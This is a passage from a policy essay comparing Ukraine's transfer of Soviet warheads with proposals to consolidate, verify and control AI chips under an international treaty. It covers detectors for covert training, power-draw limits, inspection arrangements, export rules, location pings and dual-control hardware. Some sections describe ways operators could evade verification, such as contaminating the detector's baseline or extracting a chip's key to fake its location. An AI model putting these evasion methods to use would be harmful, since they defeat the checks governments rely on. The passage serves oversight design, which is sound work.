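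Disguises also make training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Varying the amount of work in each step hid training best in the simulation, but in small-scale training it took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. A cheater who needed three times as many chips would have to acquire and hide them all.

False alarms are a practical problem. At the 1 percent rate used for the five-minute observations, a data center that declared all its work would still set off about three alarms a day. The figure for a full day assumes a much stricter rate of one false alarm in a thousand runs. Kimpson's detector also reacts to any undeclared work, so it would flag harmless work such as a weather simulation that someone forgot to report.

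Kimpson demonstrated a more serious weakness in his method. The detector needs a recording of honest work to compare against, and the operator controls the chip while inspectors make that recording. When he mixed 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 stretches of honest work used to set the alarm level, the detector missed every part of the best-hidden training run. It raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson compares this to a known problem with checking warheads against a template, which is a measurement of a warhead accepted as real. Inspectors first have to be sure that the template warhead was genuine.

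These detectors recognize kinds of work but cannot measure how much computing took place, and power use is a poor measure of it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could go undetected even with a perfect power meter. The energy an operation takes depends on the voltage, the values being multiplied and the precision of the numbers. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. The hidden work can also use less precise numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast.

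In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could have done at the declared precision. Letting inspectors rerun the declared work, along with the tightest other restrictions in the study, cut this to 5.9 percent. In the data center with 100,000 H100s, that would be equivalent to 5,900 chips, which would perform 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the 10²⁴ limit in about two days. This estimate is rough because it applies a result for one type of chip to another, but it suggests that at the largest sites even a small percentage of unexplained computing is enough for a forbidden run, and that inspectors would have to combine power readings with other evidence.

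The other evidence could come from network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and from people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation, whereas governments will probably be able to evade the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have had many potential informants. This advantage is shrinking as AI systems do more of the work.

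The 2026 results are encouraging on the narrow question of how to tell whether a chip is training a model. They come from single chips, small groups of chips and simulations. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check a working data center whose owner was trying to deceive them.

### When the checking begins

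Koopmanschap and Barten class chip consolidation as "preparatory infrastructure", meaning that it makes other controls possible. Of the eight proposals they compared, only the MIRI draft includes it. Consolidation gives inspectors access to the chips, but nearly all the work described above would remain.

Moving the warheads accomplished far more at once than moving chips would. After the last train left Ukraine in 1996, the country could no longer use, sell or lose a Soviet warhead, and nobody had to monitor what it did with them. Some weapons-grade uranium remained at a research institute, but the main task was over. Under a chip agreement, inspectors would start work once the chips had been moved, and they would have to keep checking how the chips were used for as long as the chips could run.

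## Who would hold them

Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, the country many of its politicians feared most. Russia was still the obvious custodian for practical and legal reasons, but no country is in the same position with AI chips.

### Why the warheads went to Russia

Russia already had more than two thirds of the Soviet stockpile, all four plants that assembled and dismantled Soviet warheads, and the main design laboratories. Ukraine had a large missile factory and Kazakhstan had a test site, which it closed in August 1991, but neither country could build, overhaul or take apart a warhead.

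The law also favored Russia. The NPT recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, and the Soviet Union was one of them. In December 1991, the leaders of the other republics meeting at Alma-Ata backed Russia's claim to the Soviet seat at the United Nations, and governments soon treated Russia as taking the Soviet Union's place under the NPT too. If Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited the same status, the number of recognized nuclear powers would have risen from five to eight.

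Not all officials in Washington wanted Russia to have the weapons. Pifer recounts that some in the Bush administration saw a Ukrainian nuclear force as protection against a resurgent Russia, and thought the fewer weapons Moscow had, the better. Secretary of State James Baker saw nothing to gain from nuclear rivalries between Russia and its neighbors. He argued for a single nuclear successor to the Soviet Union, and nobody in the government challenged him.

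Washington had two further reasons to hurry. The Clinton administration wanted NPT members to extend the treaty indefinitely at a conference in 1995, and persuading them would be harder if the Soviet collapse had just created new nuclear powers. It also wanted START I in force so that it could move on to START II, which would ban the land-based missiles with several warheads that had worried American planners since the 1970s.

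Moscow first wanted to keep the strategic weapons under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. When that proved unworkable, it set out to bring all the warheads to Russia. In January 1992, the American diplomat Reginald Bartholomew suggested that Russia might sign a START I protocol alone and settle matters with the other three republics itself, perhaps keeping some Russian strategic weapons on their territory. Russia liked this idea, but the other three insisted on signing as equals, and by April Washington was pushing for the five-country agreement that became the Lisbon Protocol.

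### What Ukraine objected to

Many members of Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, regarded Russia as the main threat to their country's independence. The Russian parliament kept disputing the status of Crimea and its port, Sevastopol, and the two governments also quarreled over the Black Sea Fleet, gas debts and the marking of their border. Ukrainian nationalists, and some officials, thought a nuclear deterrent might keep Russia out. Others believed the rest of the world would never let Ukraine both keep the weapons and remain independent.

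When Kravchuk halted shipments of tactical warheads to Russia in early 1992, his government wanted international supervision of the dismantling. It dropped that demand in April, and Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the work instead. Ukraine distrusted Russia but had no neutral body to confirm what its observers saw there.

The Lisbon Protocol was also disputed because Ukrainian negotiators disliked its inequality. Pifer remarks that it could hardly have been equal, since its purpose was to leave Russia as the only successor state with strategic weapons. In November 1993 the Rada approved START I but rejected the commitment to join the NPT, and it agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads. Kravchuk said the next day that all of them had to be eliminated.

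By then Russia and Ukraine had already tried to settle the matter between themselves, but the deal Kravchuk and Yeltsin reached at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993 collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks directly, and both sides welcomed it. Russia knew that Washington wanted the same outcome, while Ukraine expected better terms with the Americans involved. Ukraine accepted Russia as an unwelcome custodian partly because the United States, a stronger outsider, brokered the deal and helped pay for it.

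### No such country for chips

The United States would be the natural recipient of the world's AI chips, based on its share of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is there, about the same as the share of Soviet warheads that were in Russia. But Russia also had the warhead factories and a recognized legal status, whereas the main manufacturer of advanced chips is Taiwanese and no treaty recognizes anyone's right to hold chips.

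A recipient would also gain more from chips than Russia gained from warheads. Russia already had at least 16,000 warheads, by the lower of Cheney's figures, so several thousand more added little to its power. Chips would be useful as soon as they were plugged in. American capacity would grow by about a seventh if China sent the United States its roughly 10 percent of the world's computing power, while Chinese capacity would grow more than eightfold if the United States sent its chips to China.

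Both governments are moving in the other direction. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed that the most advanced chip China may buy under license is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer in the company's top tier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that Chinese companies were ordering very few of them because China was trying to build its own. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, extending them to data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

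A neutral country could not easily take the chips either. At 700 watts each, 20 million H100s would draw 14 gigawatts, and the data centers housing them would draw perhaps 28 in total, about four times Switzerland's average electricity demand. Newer chips do more computing per watt, but the stock of chips has also grown since the end of 2025. The host would need new power stations. It would also physically hold most of the world's AI computing power, so others might see it as less neutral.

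### Four possible arrangements

Under the main proposals, most chips would therefore stay with their owners or go to an organization rather than a country. The proposals differ in who would gain power.

| Arrangement | Who would have the chips | Who would gain most power |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection in place under a US–Chinese council | Present owners, in their own countries | The United States and China |
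| Supplier agreement with an international agency | Buyers in countries that pass the agency's checks | Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines |
| International organization holding most of the chips | The organization, on a host country's territory | Its leading members and the host |
| Hyperscalers under public supervision | The companies | The companies and their home governments |

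Under the first arrangement, proposed in the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Neither country would have to give its chips to the other, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on its rival.

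An agreement between the United States and China alone would not stop everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

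The weakness of inspecting chips in place is that the government that keeps them on its territory can expel the inspectors and use the chips as it likes. Ukraine, by contrast, could stop a trainload of warheads from leaving but could not get back those that had already left.

The second arrangement relies on trade. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor safety rules in each country and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. Its members would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, and would later add records of who had held it, random audits and security features in the hardware. Access to advanced chips would give countries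 a reason to join, and nobody would have to move the chips they already held.

This gives the suppliers leverage over countries that need imports. That leverage is less useful against China, which could eventually make its own chips, though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. The suppliers also have no direct control over chips a country has already bought.

An international organization with its own chips would, in principle, remove the fear that one power controls everything. The closest arrangement in Belfield's paper is narrower, with the United States, its allies and private companies jointly carrying out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot, then bring in the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse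 than one run by a single company or state. But China might well see it as an American project despite the other members.

A global organization would still need land and electricity from some country. The IAEA has a small version of this arrangement. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium, up to 90 tons, at a plant in Kazakhstan, for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel on the market. The fuel sits untouched until a country needs it. Chips would be in use every day, so the organization's members would have to decide constantly who could use them and for what. The former Soviet republics failed to share control of one arsenal through the Commonwealth, even though their officers came from the same army. If the organization did succeed, whoever came to dominate it would have the kind of power that the blogger thedavidsj warns about.

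Supervising the hyperscalers would be the quickest option to start, because they already have the buildings, the staff and most of the chips. In Belfield's account of how national rules might develop, companies would need approval before their largest training runs, and big data centers would give auditors anonymized reports of their chip use. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared run. A government could bar a company that broke the rules from accumulating more chips.

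Belfield writes that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A larger problem is that China has no reason to trust American companies that only Washington supervises. The hyperscalers could run the chips day to day under an international agreement, but only if Chinese inspectors could visit their data centers and American inspectors could visit Chinese ones.

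The easiest combination to imagine is therefore the first and last arrangements, with companies operating the chips where they are and a council sending inspectors. This avoids most of the fight over who would hold the chips, but it depends more than the others on agreement between Washington and Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing agree on

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Their officials held a dialogue in September 2026, while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned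 a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, as Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the US and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

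Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump spoke of more cooperation on super intelligence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major military action by itself. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement.

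In Shenzhen, Trump also told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but the United States would not allow regulation that stifled it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents his remarks as a rejection of global rules. Analysts told CNA that the new American chip restrictions would test the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

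Both governments say that AI is risky and that people should stay in charge of it. In these talks, neither has proposed capping training runs, registering chips or admitting the other's inspectors. The incident channel is more modest than the advance warnings of major training runs that MIRI imagines.

Washington and Moscow were much closer in 1992 than Washington and Beijing are now. Pifer explains that both insisted, at a minimum, that Ukraine give up the strategic weapons on its territory, and they differed mainly over how. They were also asking other countries to give something up, whereas the United States and China would have to accept limits on themselves while each suspected that the other might cheat. They may find it easier to agree on limits for everyone else, which would put other countries in roughly Ukraine's position.

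### The Budapest assurances

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They promised not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their own interests. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would ask the UN Security Council to help. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with one narrow exception, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Kazakhstan and Belarus received nearly identical promises.

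None of the three powers promised to defend Ukraine. The Ukrainians had wanted security guarantees, a term that American lawyers thought would imply the use of military force. The Americans would give only "assurances", and they stated for the negotiating record that this word meant something narrower, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts used the word for guarantees. In 2013, Belarus complained that American sanctions broke the promise not to use economic pressure. The US government replied that it had aimed the sanctions at human rights abuses, and that the memorandum was not legally binding.

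In February 2014 Russian troops seized airports and other key sites in Crimea, and Russia annexed the peninsula the next month. Its president, Vladimir Putin, argued that a revolution had produced a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Two years later his foreign minister claimed that the Budapest Memorandum contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. This is false, since its first promise is to respect Ukraine's borders. The United States and Britain gave Ukraine money and military aid and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they ruled out fighting for Ukraine.

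Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the Munich Security Conference on February 19, 2022, that his country had asked three times since 2014, without success, for the consultations the memorandum provides for. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later.

Russia took custody of Ukraine's warheads and later attacked Ukraine. It could also veto any Security Council action against itself. A council led by the United States and China would have the same flaw if either country could block action on its own violations.

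### What a state that gives up chips could expect

One reading of this history is that no country should give up a source of power in exchange for a promise. Stephen Harper, then Canada's prime minister, said in March 2014 that Russia's breach had given other countries a new reason to arm themselves. On this view, a country such as India or Brazil should be wary if the two leading AI powers ask it to forgo large training runs and offer access and security in return. The two powers could withdraw both later, when the country had no leading models of its own.

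The opposing reading is that Ukraine made a reasonable choice among bad ones. The warheads were wearing out. Ukrainian officials expected political pressure from Moscow and could not see how keeping the warheads would help them resist it, but keeping them would certainly harm relations with the United States and Europe. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* describes the outcome as a win for Ukraine, Russia and the United States. It was written for the twentieth anniversary of the Trilateral Statement in January 2014, a month before Russian troops moved into Crimea. Ukraine received assurances, compensation and help with dismantling, and it avoided the kind of isolation that North Korea and Iran faced.

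The invasion weakens the claim that the deal made Ukraine safer, but it does not show that Ukraine could have kept a working deterrent. Nobody can know whether an arsenal that might not have worked would have made Russia hesitate. The evidence about the deal's terms is clearer. Ukraine could stop shipping warheads if the reactor fuel didn't arrive, but the assurances about its borders had to hold for decades after it had lost its bargaining power, and they lasted 19 years.

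Chips differ from warheads in ways that help a state that joins the agreement. Nobody expects a few thousand chips to deter an invasion, so most countries would lose income and influence rather than their main protection. That could change if advanced AI became decisive in war. A state whose chips stayed on its own territory could also send the inspectors home and resume training if the others broke their word, an option Ukraine lacked. That option also makes the agreement less reliable for everyone else.

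A country that sent its chips abroad and used them over the network would have no such protection. The American restrictions of November 2026 on Chinese customers renting computing power show how quickly a government can try to cut off such access. Such a country would be wise to insist on keeping enough chips at home, under inspection, to run its hospitals and public services if it lost the connection.

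## Who could already control the warheads, and who can control the chips

When Ukraine became independent, officers in Moscow could already prevent anyone in Ukraine from launching the missiles based there. Nobody has similar control over the world's AI chips. A company that buys chips can run whatever it likes on them from the day they arrive, without a code or the maker's permission.

### Codes in Moscow

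Three people could set a Soviet nuclear launch in motion: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command. An officer with a communications briefcase stayed close to each of them. The briefcase let the official confer with the other two and authorize the General Staff to act, but it had no launch button. The General Staff held the codes that unlocked the strategic missiles. It would have sent the codes with the launch order to crews in underground command posts, and could also send commands straight to the silos.

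The missiles had coded locks, so a crew could not simply fire them without orders. Some older tactical weapons had weaker locks or none, and a group that seized one might have been able to set it off. This is probably one reason Moscow pulled the tactical weapons back first.

A separate organization, the 12th Main Directorate of the Defense Ministry, stored, transported and serviced the warheads and kept the records. Once a warhead was on a missile, the rocket forces guarded it. The people who handled the weapons couldn't launch them on their own, because the authority to order a launch belonged to others.

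This system protected against a rebellious republic better than against a power struggle in Moscow. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters isolated Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, so for about three days he had no control over the weapons. The other two briefcases belonged to men whose loyalties were in doubt.

### The joint command

The Commonwealth of Independent States took over this system almost unchanged. Its members agreed in Minsk on December 30, 1991, that Russia's president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, with the consent of the presidents of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus and after consulting the other members. Yeltsin already had Gorbachev's briefcase, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defense minister, kept his own when he became commander of the joint forces.

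The other three presidents had a veto on paper. By most accounts they got a special telephone line for consultations, but no codes and no device that could physically block a launch. If Yeltsin and the General Staff had ignored a veto, the three presidents could only have protested.

The joint command lasted about eighteen months. Russia set up its own defense ministry in May 1992 and wanted the strategic forces under it. Ukraine was building its own army and distrusted a joint army that Russia would dominate. In June 1993, the Commonwealth's defense ministers abolished the joint command. Shaposhnikov left for a post in the Russian government, and his briefcase went to Russia's defense minister. This changed little in practice, since the codes had been in Moscow all along.

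### Could Ukraine have taken control?

A country may have a weapon on its territory but not guard it, or guard it but be unable to launch it. Ukraine had the warheads on its territory from the start, and during 1992 it also took what it called administrative control of the forces that operated them. It paid and housed the troops, who swore loyalty to Ukraine, but it still could not launch the missiles.

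Even who guarded the weapons in Ukraine was disputed. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, testified in 1993 that the bomber crews and the units responsible for nuclear munitions there had joined the Ukrainian armed forces. He cited General Yevgeny Maslin, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, who had reportedly said that Russia had in effect lost control of the weapons in Ukraine. But Moscow still had operational control of the missiles. There was little dispute in Belarus and Kazakhstan, because both let Russia take over the rocket troops.

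Codes only delay someone who has the weapon and enough time. Ukraine had engineers who had designed and built missiles and their guidance systems, and they could have tried to bypass the locks or replace the electronics. According to some estimates from late 1993, Ukraine would break the codes between that December and March 1994. Budjeryn thinks it would have needed 12 to 18 months to establish full operational control. These estimates may be for different tasks, since a country that has defeated the locks still needs target data, a way to send orders that its own crews will trust, and some warning of an attack.

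If Ukraine had started in July 1993, when its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons, it would have finished between July 1994 and January 1995, by Budjeryn's estimate. Russia and the United States would probably have noticed the work. Budjeryn expects Ukraine would have faced Western sanctions and probably Russian retaliation.

Ukraine also depended on Russia for maintenance. Ukrainian factories had built the 46 missiles with ten warheads each, but a Russian factory had built the other 130, and only Russia could overhaul the warheads. Under one of the agreements signed at Massandra in September 1993, Russia would service the missiles, but that agreement collapsed with the rest of the deal. That year Russian officials warned that warheads in crowded Ukrainian depots were becoming unsafe. They had an interest in saying so, but Ukraine could not easily dismiss the warnings. Under the Trilateral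 Statement of January 1994, Russia kept servicing the warheads until they left Ukraine.

Maintenance therefore limited how long Ukraine could hold out. Even if it had broken the codes, only Russia could have kept the arsenal working.

### What comes with a chip

As with the warheads, the country where a chip is located, the party that guards it and the party that uses it can all be different. A data center in Malaysia might belong to an American company and rent its chips to a Chinese one. Malaysia could send in the police, the American company could cut off the customer, and the Chinese company would decide what to compute. But when the same company owns and uses the chips, it can run them without needing anything like the General Staff's codes.

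Nobody has a complete register of AI chips, whereas the 12th Main Directorate knew where its warheads were, even if it would not tell the Americans. Nvidia knows who bought its chips, but not everyone those buyers resold them to, and its records don't cover Huawei's sales. This is one reason estimates of chip smuggling vary so widely.

Several existing or proposed tools would give somebody part of the control that Moscow had.

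| Tool | Who could use it | Against whom it works | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' firmware and support | Chip designers, and governments that can give them orders | Owners who need updates or repairs | Yes, but without a known way to shut down chips remotely |
| Export licenses | The United States and other supplier countries | Foreign buyers, mainly before delivery | Yes |
| Cloud operators' control of their chips | The operators, and governments that can give them orders | Customers who rent | Yes |
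| Location checks | Makers, owners and export officials | Smugglers and dishonest resellers | On a small share of chips |
| Secure hardware | Whoever holds the keys, perhaps several governments together | Owners, including governments | No |

### Makers, licenses and cloud companies

Firmware is the basic software a device needs to run. Chip makers sign it cryptographically so that their chips accept only genuine versions. A maker could in principle write a version that limited what the chip would do, but the owner would have to install it, and an owner planning to break an agreement would keep the old one. Nvidia has also campaigned against building chips with a way to disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

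A chip's maker can also refuse repairs and updates, much as Russia could with the warheads, but this would probably work too slowly. A chip contains nothing like tritium that has to be replaced, and an owner with thousands of chips can use some for spare parts. Developers stop training leading models on a chip about four years after its release anyway, and a forbidden training run might take only weeks.

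Export licenses have more force, because a government can refuse a sale. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has also required a license for chips that will go into data centers anywhere that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the requirement is meant to bring the rules for remote use closer to those for shipping chips.

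The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that comes to 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s.

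At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 760 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The American threshold of 760 chips is nearly fifty times the draft's 16, but the rule has a different purpose. It limits what Chinese companies can rent and leaves everyone else free to train models of any size.

The rule does apply to some chips after they are sold. If a data center abroad starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it may need a license even if its present owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau can withhold the next shipment, and American courts can punish people within their jurisdiction, but no official in Washington can stop chips that are already running. Morrison Foerster also report new license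 requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters.

A cloud company can immediately cut off a customer's access to its chips, even while they are running, by closing the customer's account. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their chips in early 2026, so a few cloud companies could have halted most of their training. A US government with the necessary legal powers could order the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity to cut off access in the same way.

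Cloud companies' power to cut off their customers is the closest that anyone comes to Moscow's position in 1991. But most of the five also train models of their own, and no outsider could cut them off. The order would also have to come from Washington. If either the United States or China broke an agreement, the other could not turn off the data centers there. Moscow's codes, by contrast, kept Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus from using the warheads, and these were the three countries that had to give them up.

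### How to tell where a chip is

A location check is meant to reveal whether a chip has left its permitted location. The version lawmakers discuss most is the ping, in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, which can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. To get around the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and have another computer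 in Singapore reply in its place, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of the key.

Since December 2025, Nvidia has had software called Fleet Intelligence that estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The company also checks customers' sites in person after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that this approach is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

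The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and a smaller share of today's stock. Customers run the software themselves to prove to American auditors that their chips are where they should be. This suits an honest company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler would not install it. Auditors could still use gaps in the records to decide where to start asking questions.

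### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the congressional record at wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

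The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, but its chances had improved. In July, senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach three bills, presumably the same three, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet released the final text. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the measures up to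 a 65 percent chance of passing.

Chip companies have given conflicting answers about whether the checks are possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

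*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The department could choose pings or settle for "periodic" inspections or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted a certificate from an American company that kept continuous control of its own chips abroad.

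For an international agreement, the bill has two larger limits. First, it covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, whereas most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Second, it would help the United States track where chips are but not control whether they run, like having an inventory of Soviet warheads without the codes. The bill's text, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it, does not require anything that would hamper a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). The group presents this as a virtue because it regards such mechanisms as vulnerabilities.

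Foster wants to go further and intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If the chip itself enforced a license that expired regularly, whoever issued the license would have something like the General Staff's power over the missiles.

### Hardware that two rivals could trust

Neither China nor the United States would accept chips that the other could turn off. Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to solve this problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by proposing a second processor for each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce agreed rules on its future use.

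Aarne and Petrie expect most of the security features on existing chips to be too weak. Companies designed them for commercial customers, under pressure to release new chips quickly, and not to withstand a government. A joint design, in which each side had to justify every choice to the other, would make it harder to hide a flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, which would give a Chinese engineer reason to question American design choices.

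If the two sides could not work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build its own casing, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the parts might raise the added cost from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

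The paired processors would let each side enforce a refusal, which the Minsk agreement did not. Ukraine's president had a right to refuse a launch but no means of enforcing it, whereas a refusal by either side's processor would stop the machine. This is the comparison's strongest case for building new controls instead of copying old ones. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc alone designed the processor for the other's chips, it might exploit a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict them. Using two processors reduces that risk but creates another, because either government could stop the machine by making its own processor disagree.

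A secure chip would also need a good deal of supervision. An attacker could compromise the factory, steal chips on the way to a data center, or tamper with them once they are installed. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors to oversee production and an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. Chips without the new hardware would have to be registered too, so the inventory that Article V calls for would still be necessary.

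They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly and that a very secure one would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in restrictions are more than five years from wide use. Most progress so far has been in locating chips. Fleet Intelligence reached 100,000 chips within about a year of its announcement because it is software for chips that customers already have. Hardware that two rival governments both trust is still a proposal, and no international body exists to approve a design.

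### How much would have to be built

When the Soviet Union ended, Moscow inherited a nearly complete system of control, including the codes, the crews' training, the depots, the records and the specialists. Nine days after the Alma-Ata agreement, the republics could appoint a new commander and leave nearly everything under him unchanged. But they lacked an agreed right to command and a way for Ukraine to check what Russia did.

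Some of what is needed to control chips, including the physical means, does not yet exist. The United States could use licenses and cloud companies to put heavy pressure on much of the world within weeks. For control that also bound the United States and China, governments would have to build a register of chips, reliable location checks and some means of stopping a chip whose owner refused to cooperate. Until then, the best substitute is to have inspectors on site and, at worst, someone there controlling the power supply. Chip consolidation therefore has to come early in an agreement, whereas the warheads were under central control before anyone moved them.

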